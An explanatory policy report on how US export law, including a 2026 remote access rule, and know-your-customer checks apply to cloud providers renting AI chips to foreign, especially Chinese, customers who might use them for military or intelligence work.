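# How US cloud providers could keep rented AI chips from serving foreign military and intelligence work

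## What a cloud provider rents out and what it can see

Cloud computing is the rental of computers over a network. The provider owns the data centres, keeps the machines powered, cooled and connected, and charges customers for the time they use. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are the largest US providers. Some of their machines contain AI chips, which are processors, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. A customer in Jakarta can use a chip in Virginia without having physical access to it.

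The US government restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips, above all to China, and renting has been a way round the restriction. McGuire pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies could still rent US AI chips through the cloud, although export controls barred them from owning the same chips. US officials worry that some of this rented computing could serve foreign military or intelligence work that threatens US national security. Most of what foreign customers do with rented chips is unrelated to such work, and a provider's work for the US military is a separate matter. A guardrail here is any technical or organisational measure a provider uses to prevent, detect or stop a prohibited use.

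### Export controls in brief

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls on commercial goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It introduced its main controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites China's defence modernisation and its strategy of military-civil fusion, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes as applying commercial advances in chips and AI to military purposes. One commenter objected that Chinese weapons mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) accepts this for some weapons but says that advanced chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design new weapons. If BIS is right about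 design, the cloud matters a good deal, because design work can be done remotely on rented chips.

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technology to certain places or people, or for certain uses. It suits shipping chips better than renting them out, because a rented chip stays in the data centre and only instructions and results travel. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in 2023 that BIS did not regard providing cloud computing as subject to its export regulations. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, instead applies to the chips, requiring licences for those in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies from certain countries.

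Those countries are Group D:5 on the BIS list, plus Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes D:5 as the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which here includes Hong Kong. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) applied an existing licence requirement to any entity headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is headquartered there. This includes a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company.

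BIS measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. A chip that does half as many operations on numbers twice as long has the same TPP. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) puts Nvidia's H200 at about 15,800, or nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, at about 2,400. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) gives 4,800 as a threshold in the October 2023 controls, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review for some chips below 21,000 exported to China. The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual values, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site. The remote access rule applies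 above a total of 12,000,000, or roughly 760 H200s.

### From an account to a running machine

To rent from a cloud provider, a customer opens an account by giving a name, a billing address and a means of payment, and sometimes an identity document or a tax number. The customer then chooses a region, which is where the data centre is located and can be outside the customer's own country. When BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule, it had in mind that customers can reach advanced US computing through data centres outside the restricted countries.

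The customer then chooses which machines to rent. A server in an AI data centre holds ordinary processors, AI chips, network links and storage. Customers often rent a virtual machine, a portion of a server that has its own operating system and that the provider's software separates from the rest. They can instead rent "bare metal", which means they get the whole physical server and are responsible for all the software on it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what providers could contribute to AI regulation, notes that the provider still controls the network when it rents out bare metal.

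Training a large model takes more chips than one server holds, so the customer rents a cluster of servers on a network fast enough for the chips to exchange intermediate results throughout the job. The training data, the code and the finished model sit in rented storage. The provider's management software records which customer has which machines, and for how long. A customer that rents 64 chips for ten days is billed for 15,360 chip-hours.

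With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or rented machines, the provider supplies the hardware and the customer controls the software. With a managed AI service, the provider runs a model on machines it chooses, and the customer sends requests and gets answers back, usually paying by the amount of text rather than by the hour. An AI company may sell a managed service to the public while renting the machines for it from a cloud provider. The AI company then handles the requests, and the cloud provider has one large customer with a heavy load.

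Providers also sell capacity to resellers, which sell it on to their own customers. The provider contracts with the reseller and may never learn whose job is running. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to address this. *Can BIS Control the Cloud* (Welch 2024) reports that the rule would have required US providers to make sure their foreign resellers also identified customers.

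### What the provider sees by default

The table shows what a provider can see under each arrangement if it takes no special measures. The column on rented machines is based on Heim and colleagues, who used the privacy policies of large and small providers and conversations with them, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. Their study doesn't cover managed services, so the other two columns are based on how those services work.

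| | Rented machines | Managed AI service | Capacity sold through a reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | The customer's | The customer's, but not those of people using the customer's own app | The reseller's |
| Machines and chip-hours | Yes, from billing | Yes, though many customers may share a machine | Yes, perhaps only as the reseller's total |
| Power draw and network traffic | Yes: amounts and patterns | Yes, mixed across customers | Yes, without the final user's name |
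| Activity inside the chip | Some providers collect it; hard on bare metal | Yes | As for rented machines |
| Code and data | No | Requests and answers pass through the provider's systems | No |
| Purpose | Only what the customer declares | Sometimes apparent from the requests | Only what the reseller passes on |

A provider can trust some of this information more than the rest. Customers can fake much of what they give about themselves, including the internet address they connect from. But Heim and colleagues judge it highly difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify billing records of how many machines it used or for how long. Power draw and traffic fall in between, because a customer can disguise a job by running it in an unusual way, but doing so wastes computing.

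Even billing records give clues about how a customer is using the chips. In Welch's article, the analyst Tim Fist says a customer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a high-speed network is probably not just hosting a website. He adds that more detailed checks will probably be needed to avoid false alarms and to catch jobs that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Providers of rented machines typically cannot inspect or keep customers' code and data. This is deliberate, since customers would be unlikely to put trade secrets or medical records on machines whose owner might read them. Confidential computing, a hardware protection, hides code and data from the provider even while they are in use. In a managed service, however, the provider's own model processes the request, so the provider is technically able to examine it. Whether it stores requests, and whether staff may read them, depends on the contract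 and privacy law.

### Four military jobs and their civilian twins

US rules define military and intelligence use in several ways, some much narrower than others. The narrowest definition that matters here is "military-intelligence end use". BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines it as developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of the intelligence or reconnaissance arm of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. The countries it covers are not the same as those in Country Group D:5. A missile unit or a civilian spy agency falls outside this definition, though other rules may cover it. Congress used a wider phrase, closer to what people usually have in mind, when it extended BIS's authority over the activities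 of US persons in December 2022 to cover support for "foreign military, security, or intelligence services".

An older annex to the export regulations, *Military End-Use Examples for Section 744.17* (2003), lists military uses of general-purpose processors, including targeting radar, reconnaissance drones, missiles, and surveillance systems that can support military operations. Every entry describes the system the processor serves rather than the kind of calculation it performs, which is what a cloud provider can observe. Four jobs illustrate the problem this creates.

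Suppose an engineer at an arms company wants a drone to recognise targets. The engineer labels the tanks and missile launchers in many thousands of aerial photographs, then trains a vision model on them using a rented cluster. The provider sees chips working at a fairly constant rate, heavy traffic between servers and little traffic to the outside. It would see the same activity if a firm trained a model to count lorries and shipping containers in satellite images, for sale to commodity traders. The two jobs differ in their images and labels, which are in the customer's storage.

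An intelligence service might instead take an open model, which anyone can download, and fine-tune it on intercepted messages so that it translates them, summarises them and links the names in them. Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller set of data. A law firm might fine-tune the same model on its case files. Both jobs may need only a few machines for a short time, which is a problem for guardrails that look for scale. Heim and colleagues concentrate on the largest AI systems and would ignore the vast majority of jobs on a provider's machines. That is sensible for their purpose, but it would let a small military job through.

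Running a surveillance system means using a finished model day after day, for example to match faces in camera footage against a list of wanted people. BIS takes this use seriously, and noted in its 2023 rule that it had put public security bureaus in Xinjiang under trade restrictions in 2019 over the high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs. A surveillance system takes in video and sends out short alerts, and the load on the chips goes up and down. An airport that uses cameras to measure its queues generates much the same traffic. Even the code might be identical, because one video-analysis product can serve both an airport and a security bureau, but the list of faces and the people who receive the alerts would differ.

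AI chips can also run physics simulations, so an engineer might use them to calculate the airflow and heat around a hypersonic missile without using any AI. A provider with access to the chip's internal counters could probably tell that this was not AI training, because AI jobs commonly use shorter, less precise numbers than scientific jobs do. It would have more trouble telling whether the work was military, because a space company calculating how its capsule will heat up on re-entry needs the same sort of physics at the same precision.

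A provider with good measurements could often tell which of these jobs are training, which are the daily running of a model and which are simulation, but it could not tell a military or intelligence job from its civilian twin. More precise measurement of the same signals would not help much, since the twins differ in their data, in who uses the results and sometimes in their code. The provider has a better chance with a managed service, because a customer who asks a hosted model to summarise intercepted radio messages reveals what the work is. But a customer can avoid this by running an open model on rented machines.

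The provider does at least ask for the customer's identity. This helps when the customer is an army or a company already on a government list. It helps much less when the customer is an ordinary technology company with a defence ministry among its clients, an arrangement that China's policy of military-civil fusion encourages. CSET's analysts thought it nearly impossible to establish with confidence that any Chinese entity was commercial. They concluded that some risk will remain in any business with Chinese companies, not that the US government should stop trying to identify the problematic ones.

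## What US law requires of cloud providers

Until November 2026, US export law left the renting of computers almost unregulated. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that its regulations do not cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), BIS did count shipping hardware abroad, sending software code abroad, and offering software for download there as exports. It did not count a foreigner running a program on a US server as an export if the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Someone who rents a chip is in much the same position.

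The opinions mattered little until the controls of October 2022, after which they were the reason Chinese companies could legally rent chips they could no longer buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using the chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). Huang also called remote access a feature of the earlier policy, not a loophole. That is a fair description of the law, since BIS had put its position in writing twice.

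### The overseas rentals

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a US server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million, and Indosat made them available to INF Tech. Inspur was on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, but Aivres was not. Nobody in the chain appears to have broken the law, and INF Tech said that it did no military research.

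A month later, the *Financial Times* reported a larger arrangement in Japan. Tencent, one of China's biggest internet companies, had secured most of some 15,000 Blackwell chips from a Japanese firm, Datasection, through an intermediary under a contract worth more than $1.2 billion. The US Defense Department had put Tencent on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025, and Tencent rejects that label. The list mainly affects Pentagon contracts and does not stop a company from renting computers.

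US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Rogelberg puts the value of the chips at $7.5 billion or more. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence was already an offence, but leaving them in Singapore and selling Chinese companies time on them was generally lawful. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses trade data and Chinese government records to trace routes by which chips probably enter China, including purchases by universities.

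In May 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that if US policymakers kept restricting China's access to frontier AI, they would eventually have to restrict the cloud as well. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice.

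Public reporting on INF Tech and Tencent establishes who rented the chips and roughly how many, but not that either company used them for military or intelligence work. The cases are evidence that a Chinese company could legally get large amounts of restricted computing power, and a company that intended to do such work could have done the same.

### What a provider may not knowingly support

Even under the 2009 opinion, cloud providers could not serve everyone. The Treasury Department's sanctions forbid US companies to provide services, including computer rental, to people and organisations that it has blocked. The Entity List instead restricts supplies of goods, software and technology, so a company on that list that is not also under sanctions could generally still rent a chip. A provider that checks its customers against government lists therefore has to know what each list forbids.

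BIS also has "catch-all" controls, which can apply to any item under its authority, even an office laptop, if the exporter knows that the item is for a forbidden use. One of these controls covers military-intelligence end use in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries. Because it applies to exports, it would not by itself cover a chip that stays in its data centre.

A companion control on the activities of US persons goes further, because it applies even when nothing crosses a border. US persons are US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They need a licence to "support" a military-intelligence end use, which BIS defines to include performing any contract or service that they know may assist it. If Amazon knew that a customer was the Intelligence Bureau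 of China's Joint Staff Department, it would need a licence to rent the bureau a chip in Virginia. A subsidiary that a US provider has incorporated abroad is not a US person, but its American staff are.

The control on US persons also covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles in certain countries, including China. This makes a difference to the four jobs described earlier:

- Simulating the heat around a Chinese hypersonic missile comes under the missile provision.
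- Fine-tuning a model on intercepted messages is covered if the customer works for a listed country's military intelligence arm, but probably not if it works for a civilian spy agency.
- Training a short-range drone to recognise tanks is probably outside the control, unless the drone belongs to a military reconnaissance unit.
- Matching faces for a police force is outside it too.

All of this depends on what the provider knows. BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS will infer such awareness from a company's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A sales manager who tells colleagues not to ask about a customer has probably made the company's legal position worse. But under BIS's general guidance, exporters have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless they see a warning sign or a specific rule applies.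 A provider of rented machines doesn't see the customer's code or data and usually has a plausible statement of purpose on file, so it will rarely know enough to be in violation.

BIS can supply the missing knowledge by notifying a company individually that a certain activity or customer requires a licence. After such a notice, the provider can't claim it didn't know. This is useful when US intelligence agencies know something about a customer that the provider could never find out, but only if the agencies are willing to let BIS act on it.

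In May 2025 BIS explained how these controls apply to training AI models. The guidance concerns models that parties with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau train, or have others train for them, for military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction. BIS described three ways to need a licence:

- A company exports chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them for such training.
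- A foreign cloud provider that already has the chips turns them over to such training, which BIS treats as a transfer to a new end use.
- A US person provides a service, knowing that it may assist such training.

The guidance made it harder for a cloud provider to argue that the catch-all controls covered only shipments of goods and not computing services. But it did not extend the controls to new uses. A Chinese company could still use rented chips to train a commercial chatbot, or a military model unrelated to intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, unless some other restriction applied.

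In July 2024, BIS proposed two rules that would have used the wider authority Congress gave it in December 2022. They would have replaced the narrow category of military intelligence with one for foreign government intelligence organisations generally, and added categories for companies that support a military and for security services such as police forces. US persons would have needed a licence to support them in certain countries. The drone, the spy agency and the face-matching police force would all have been much more likely to fall under the controls. BIS does not appear to have adopted either rule, so the narrower definition still applies.

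### How the remote access rule works

The licence requirement in BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 dealt with Chinese companies that owned chips abroad. It did little to restrict rental, so a Chinese company that could no longer equip its own data centre in Malaysia could still rent chips in someone else's. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance also did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

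BIS's remote access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), presents the new control as a logical extension of that licence requirement. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "AI", following an executive order that changed the government's term.) BIS's stated worry is that customers could use rented computing to train and run models that help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and on the amount of computing power, which a provider has a better chance of establishing than what the customer uses it for.

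In a hypothetical example, a US cloud company plans to send 2,000 H200 chips to a new data centre in Malaysia and rent 1,000 of them to a company headquartered in Hangzhou.

A party exporting, reexporting or transferring chips needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that they are destined for a data centre that will provide the restricted service. Here the cloud company has already agreed to the rental, so it plainly knows. A chip seller supplying somebody else's data centre may not know, so BIS says that data centres and chip exporters must perform robust due diligence, including on direct or indirect Chinese ownership. This is a stronger duty than the general one to respond to warning signs. The rule still applies if the Hangzhou company signs through a Singapore subsidiary or a reseller, because it covers indirect access and is based on the customer's ultimate parent.

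The rule applies to a "significant" volume of computing power, which means more than 12,000,000 TPP. The 1,000 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each, total about 15,800,000, so the cloud company needs a licence. If the Hangzhou company rented 700 chips, the total would be about 11,100,000 and this rule would not require a licence. BIS has said it will consider applications case by case, so a deal above the threshold is not automatically banned.

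Summaries of the rule differ on whose computing counts toward the limit. Wiley describes service to "an entity" from a restricted country, while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. Suppose two unrelated Chinese customers each rent 400 H200s in the same building. Each customer's chips total about 6,300,000 TPP, which is under the limit, but together they exceed it. A cautious provider would add the two totals.

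**Linked data centres.** According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing in data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, so a provider can't avoid the threshold merely by spreading a customer over several buildings. If the Hangzhou company rented 500 chips in Malaysia and 500 in Japan, it would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked in this way, but would not exceed it at either site if they weren't. Large cloud companies routinely connect their regions, and it is unclear how much connection makes a unified whole. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and expects the way BIS adds up computing to be a main subject of public comments.

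**Later changes of use.** Suppose the cloud company initially provides 700 chips to the Hangzhou company without a licence. A year later the customer asks for another 100, which would bring the total to about 12,600,000 TPP. BIS treats this as a change of end use and requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to get a licence. This applies even if the original shipment was lawful and the current owner had no part in it. This may be the most demanding part of the rule for a cloud provider, because it has to track each customer's usage and ownership for as long as the service lasts, while a chip seller can check a buyer before the sale.

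Under *de minimis* provisions, export rules often exempt foreign products in which US components make up only a small share. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has ruled out this exemption here, so a server assembled abroad around a covered US chip is still subject to the rule.

**Recommender systems.** The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products that an online shop displays or the videos that a social network plays next. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. That is probably true of most of them, and the exemption keeps the rule from covering a very large, ordinary use of AI chips. But it is the only part of the rule that depends on what the customer is using the chips for. A customer could declare that its cluster is for recommendations and then train a language model on it, and the provider would have to notice. Even an honest customer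 may want to use the same chips for both.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing the restricted service when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The stated consequence is difficulty getting more chips rather than an explicit penalty for the present service, but this is a serious threat to a company that must buy new chips every year or two. Morrison Foerster also warns that BIS has made contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers. A provider that did what the 2009 opinion allowed might dispute any suggestion that it had done something wrong.

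Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. This requirement does not apply to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States if the exporter files reports. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

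The imaginary cloud company can therefore send its 2,000 chips to Malaysia without a licence for the destination. It still needs a licence to serve the Hangzhou customer, because the exclusion does not cover the control on remote access. A Malaysian competitor would need a licence for the destination before it could rent a chip to anyone. This gives US cloud companies a commercial advantage in the five countries, and companies directly subject to US law will probably control more of the computing there as a result.

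Even counted as H200s, which are less powerful, the 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly rented would have come to about 36,000,000 TPP, three times the rule's threshold. The suppliers would have needed a licence for the use and, because Indosat is Indonesian, for the destination. Japan is not one of the five countries, so Datasection's chips would have needed a licence only because of Tencent. With a reported 15,000 chips, Tencent would have been far above the threshold unless its use qualified as a recommender system, which is plausible for a company that runs social networks.

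The rule could still change. It is an interim final rule, so BIS put it into force before taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The officials who will have to interpret the rule did not draft it, so providers may have to wait for guidance on questions such as what counts as "linked".

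### Chips on US soil

The remote access rule does not require a licence to rent out chips that have stayed in the United States. Some of its wording could suggest otherwise, because BIS's fuller description covers data centres "wherever located", while its summary mentions "overseas data centers".

Under the definitions in the export regulations, "wherever located" must mean anywhere outside the United States. The rule requires a licence for an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer. An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within a single foreign country. If Nvidia delivers a chip to a data centre in Virginia and the chip stays there, none of the three has happened, whoever rents it. This reading fits BIS's announcement, which gives the rule's purpose as preventing circumvention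 through data centres in third countries. Rogelberg also reports that the rule does not restrict foreign access to US data centres.

Rogelberg cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that about 13% of China's remote access to US AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. The center attributes most of that to ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. It estimates that by the end of 2026 ByteDance will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud providers. The estimate ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, so the central figure is very uncertain. But even 10,000 chips, if each is counted as equal in power to an H200, would be about thirteen times the threshold that applies abroad.

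Some of this may not be a security concern, since Rogelberg notes that part of the US rental may not serve Chinese AI laboratories, as ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business. There is also a case for preferring that Chinese companies rent in the United States, if they rent at all. Rogelberg reports Tan's view that they probably favour third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside its own borders. US courts can also order a provider in Virginia to hand over records, which is harder with an Indonesian telecoms company.

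Easier investigation is a reasonable argument for treating US data centres more leniently, but a weaker one for having no threshold there, because it helps only if somebody has a reason to investigate. Sanctions and the control on US persons both apply in Virginia, but the control on US persons depends on the provider knowing about the forbidden use. A customer above 12,000,000 TPP in Malaysia triggers an application to BIS even if nobody suspects anything, but the same customer would not trigger one in Virginia.

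It is unclear how BIS would count chips at linked sites. A provider might link a data centre in Virginia to one in Singapore, with a Chinese customer using both. The chips in Virginia would need no licence of their own, but BIS might count them when deciding whether the linked whole exceeds the threshold for the chips in Singapore. A provider in that position would be wise to ask BIS before assuming that the Virginia chips don't count.

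### Two attempts to cover the cloud directly

Congress could end the difference in how the law treats chips in Virginia and chips in Malaysia. BIS's main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives it authority over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, as well as certain activities of US persons. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access, meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS could then require a licence for the access itself, even when there is no shipment to license.

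The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It apparently had not become law by early December, and if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The bill would not ban anything immediately, because BIS would first have to decide which chips, customers and amounts of computing needed a licence. BIS could also choose to exempt US data centres for the reasons just given.

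In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule based on emergency powers over malicious foreign cyber activity instead of export law, so it could apply without an export. The rule would have required US providers of rented machines to verify the identity of foreign customers, wherever the machines were, and to report when a foreign customer trained certain large AI models. The identity checks were based on a January 2021 executive order, and the reporting requirement on one from October 2023. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed much of the basis for the reporting requirement but not for the identity checks. The department does not appear to have issued a final version of either part.

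In January 2026, BIS opened the way for China to buy some chips, such as the H200, with conditions attached. One condition, published in the Federal Register, is that the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A data centre in China that receives H200s on these terms therefore has an explicit duty to screen its remote users, while the export rules place no equivalent duty on a data centre in Virginia that rents H200s to customers in China.

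The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Subject | Required now | Only proposed | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips abroad serving D:5 or Macau companies | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP, except for commercial recommender systems | Possible changes after the comment period | Whether to accept smaller customers |
| Chips in the United States serving the same companies | No licence based on volume | Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require one | Whether to accept the customer, and how much to rent to it |
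| Military-intelligence, missile and mass-destruction uses | US persons need a licence for support they know about | July 2024 drafts covering more military, intelligence and security bodies | How actively to look for such uses when there is no warning sign |
| Identifying customers | Sanctions compliance, and due diligence on ownership under the remote access rule | January 2024 rule on verifying foreign customers of rented machines | Most other checks, including on the customer's purpose |
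| Watching what customers run | No general duty, though a provider must know enough to stay within the threshold and the recommender exemption | January 2024 reports on training large models | What to measure and how to classify it |

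## Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a procedure for establishing who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Banks use them to combat money laundering. Cloud providers need them because they cannot tell a military job from a very similar civilian one by their measurements alone. US law leaves most of this checking to the provider, and Chinese procurement records give some idea of who has rented chips as a result.

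### Chinese buyers in the tender records

Chinese public bodies publish many of their purchases. In August 2024, Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from the previous year and found that at least 11 state-linked bodies had sought restricted US technology or cloud services (carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). The table follows the list Reuters published with the story. The A100 and H100 are Nvidia chips that the US bans from export to China, AWS is Amazon Web Services, and seven yuan were worth about a dollar.

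| Body | What it sought | Sum (yuan) | Intermediary or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | AWS servers with A100s and H100s | 200,000 | Yunda Technology |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | AWS account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology |
| Zhejiang Lab | AWS computing for its language model | 184,000 planned | Says it did not buy |
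| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA (chip design) | Overseas AWS account, to use Anthropic's Claude 3 | 600,000 | Not named |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | 500 servers with eight A100s each | Not given | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management |
| Southern University of Science and Technology | One server with eight A100s, for four months | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology |
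| Tsinghua University | At least 10 servers with eight A100s each | Almost 500,000 planned | Beijing Parallel Technology |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four servers with A100s | Not given | Purchase unconfirmed |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure (academic database) | Three-year cloud account with A100s | Not given | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | OpenAI's models through Microsoft Azure | Not given | Purchase unconfirmed |
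| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens (units of text) from OpenAI's models through Azure | Not given | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology |

VOA reported that the four bodies that named AWS used Chinese intermediaries, so AWS may never have dealt with them. AWS told Reuters that the Fujian tender was mostly for skills training and that the cloud part used no restricted chips. The price supports AWS's account. Even for a single day, 85,000 yuan for 4,000 A100s would be about 12 US cents per chip-hour, a very low price for that chip.

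Most of the orders were small, except USTC's, which was for 4,000 A100s. At a TPP of about 5,000 each, those chips would total about 20,000,000 and exceed the threshold in today's remote access rule. Reuters could not identify the cloud provider behind the Hefei company, and that provider may not have been American.

None of the documents proves a military use, and several give no purpose. They are better evidence that a state-linked body could publicly advertise for US cloud services and find a Chinese company willing to supply them as an intermediary, which was legal at the time.

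*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) describes five rental contracts at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In January 2026, its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan each, for servers with eight H200s. The stated purposes were fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. In April, an institute at the university paid 375,000 yuan to use at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics simulations.

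Such simulations can be civilian, and the contracts do not specify what the institute was designing. There is also no proof that a US provider was involved, because the sellers were little-known Chinese companies and the records contain almost no information about where the servers were. Eight H200s have a combined TPP of about 126,000, roughly 1% of the remote access rule's threshold. If a US provider had supplied them, only a check on the customer would have been likely to reveal a problem.

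Two other studies deal mainly with chips that Chinese organisations bought. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 military and government records to trace a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. The study comes from WireScreen, which has a commercial interest in showing that such records are useful. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) counts at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought in about six months, using their academic status to justify the imports. An intermediary that can get a chip for a defence university can presumably also open a cloud account for that university.

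### Three designs for a check

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted the banks' procedure to the cloud. The government would set a threshold of total computation, initially about the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Providers would have to verify any customer on course to reach that threshold, trace its owners, keep records, and report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim also proposed that BIS require a licence for supplying that much computing to anyone on the Entity List.

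*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), written as advice to BIS, supported a starting threshold of 10^26 operations. That threshold suits the paper's main concern, the most capable AI models, but it would miss most of the military jobs described earlier. One of Northwestern Polytechnical's eight-chip servers, running at full speed for seven months on 8-bit numbers, would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, less than a three-hundredth of the threshold. Heim and Egan also wanted the government to monitor smaller use by collecting figures from providers every six months on how much computing each region was buying. Such figures might reveal a surge in Chinese demand, but they would not identify individual laboratories.

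The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would have required identity checks on every foreign customer of a US provider of rented machines, even one on a free trial. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, trace the proposal partly to the SolarWinds breach, in which hackers linked to Russia got into US government networks. This origin would have limited the rule's usefulness against military work. Providers would have had to find out who a customer was, but not what the customer wanted the machines for, unless the customer was training a large AI model. The department could also have exempted a provider from the identity checks if it had a good programme for deterring cyber abuse, even though such a programme might not detect a missile laboratory among the provider's customers.

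The third design is already in force, but only for chips such as the H200 that go to China under the January 2026 export policy. Besides the duty on the receiving data centre to screen its users, BIS attached these conditions:

- The exporter confirms that nobody on the Entity List, and no "military end user" or "military-intelligence end user", will get remote access.
- The exporter sends BIS a description of the data centre's customer checks.
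- The exporter lists the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- A data centre that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Nor may it give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

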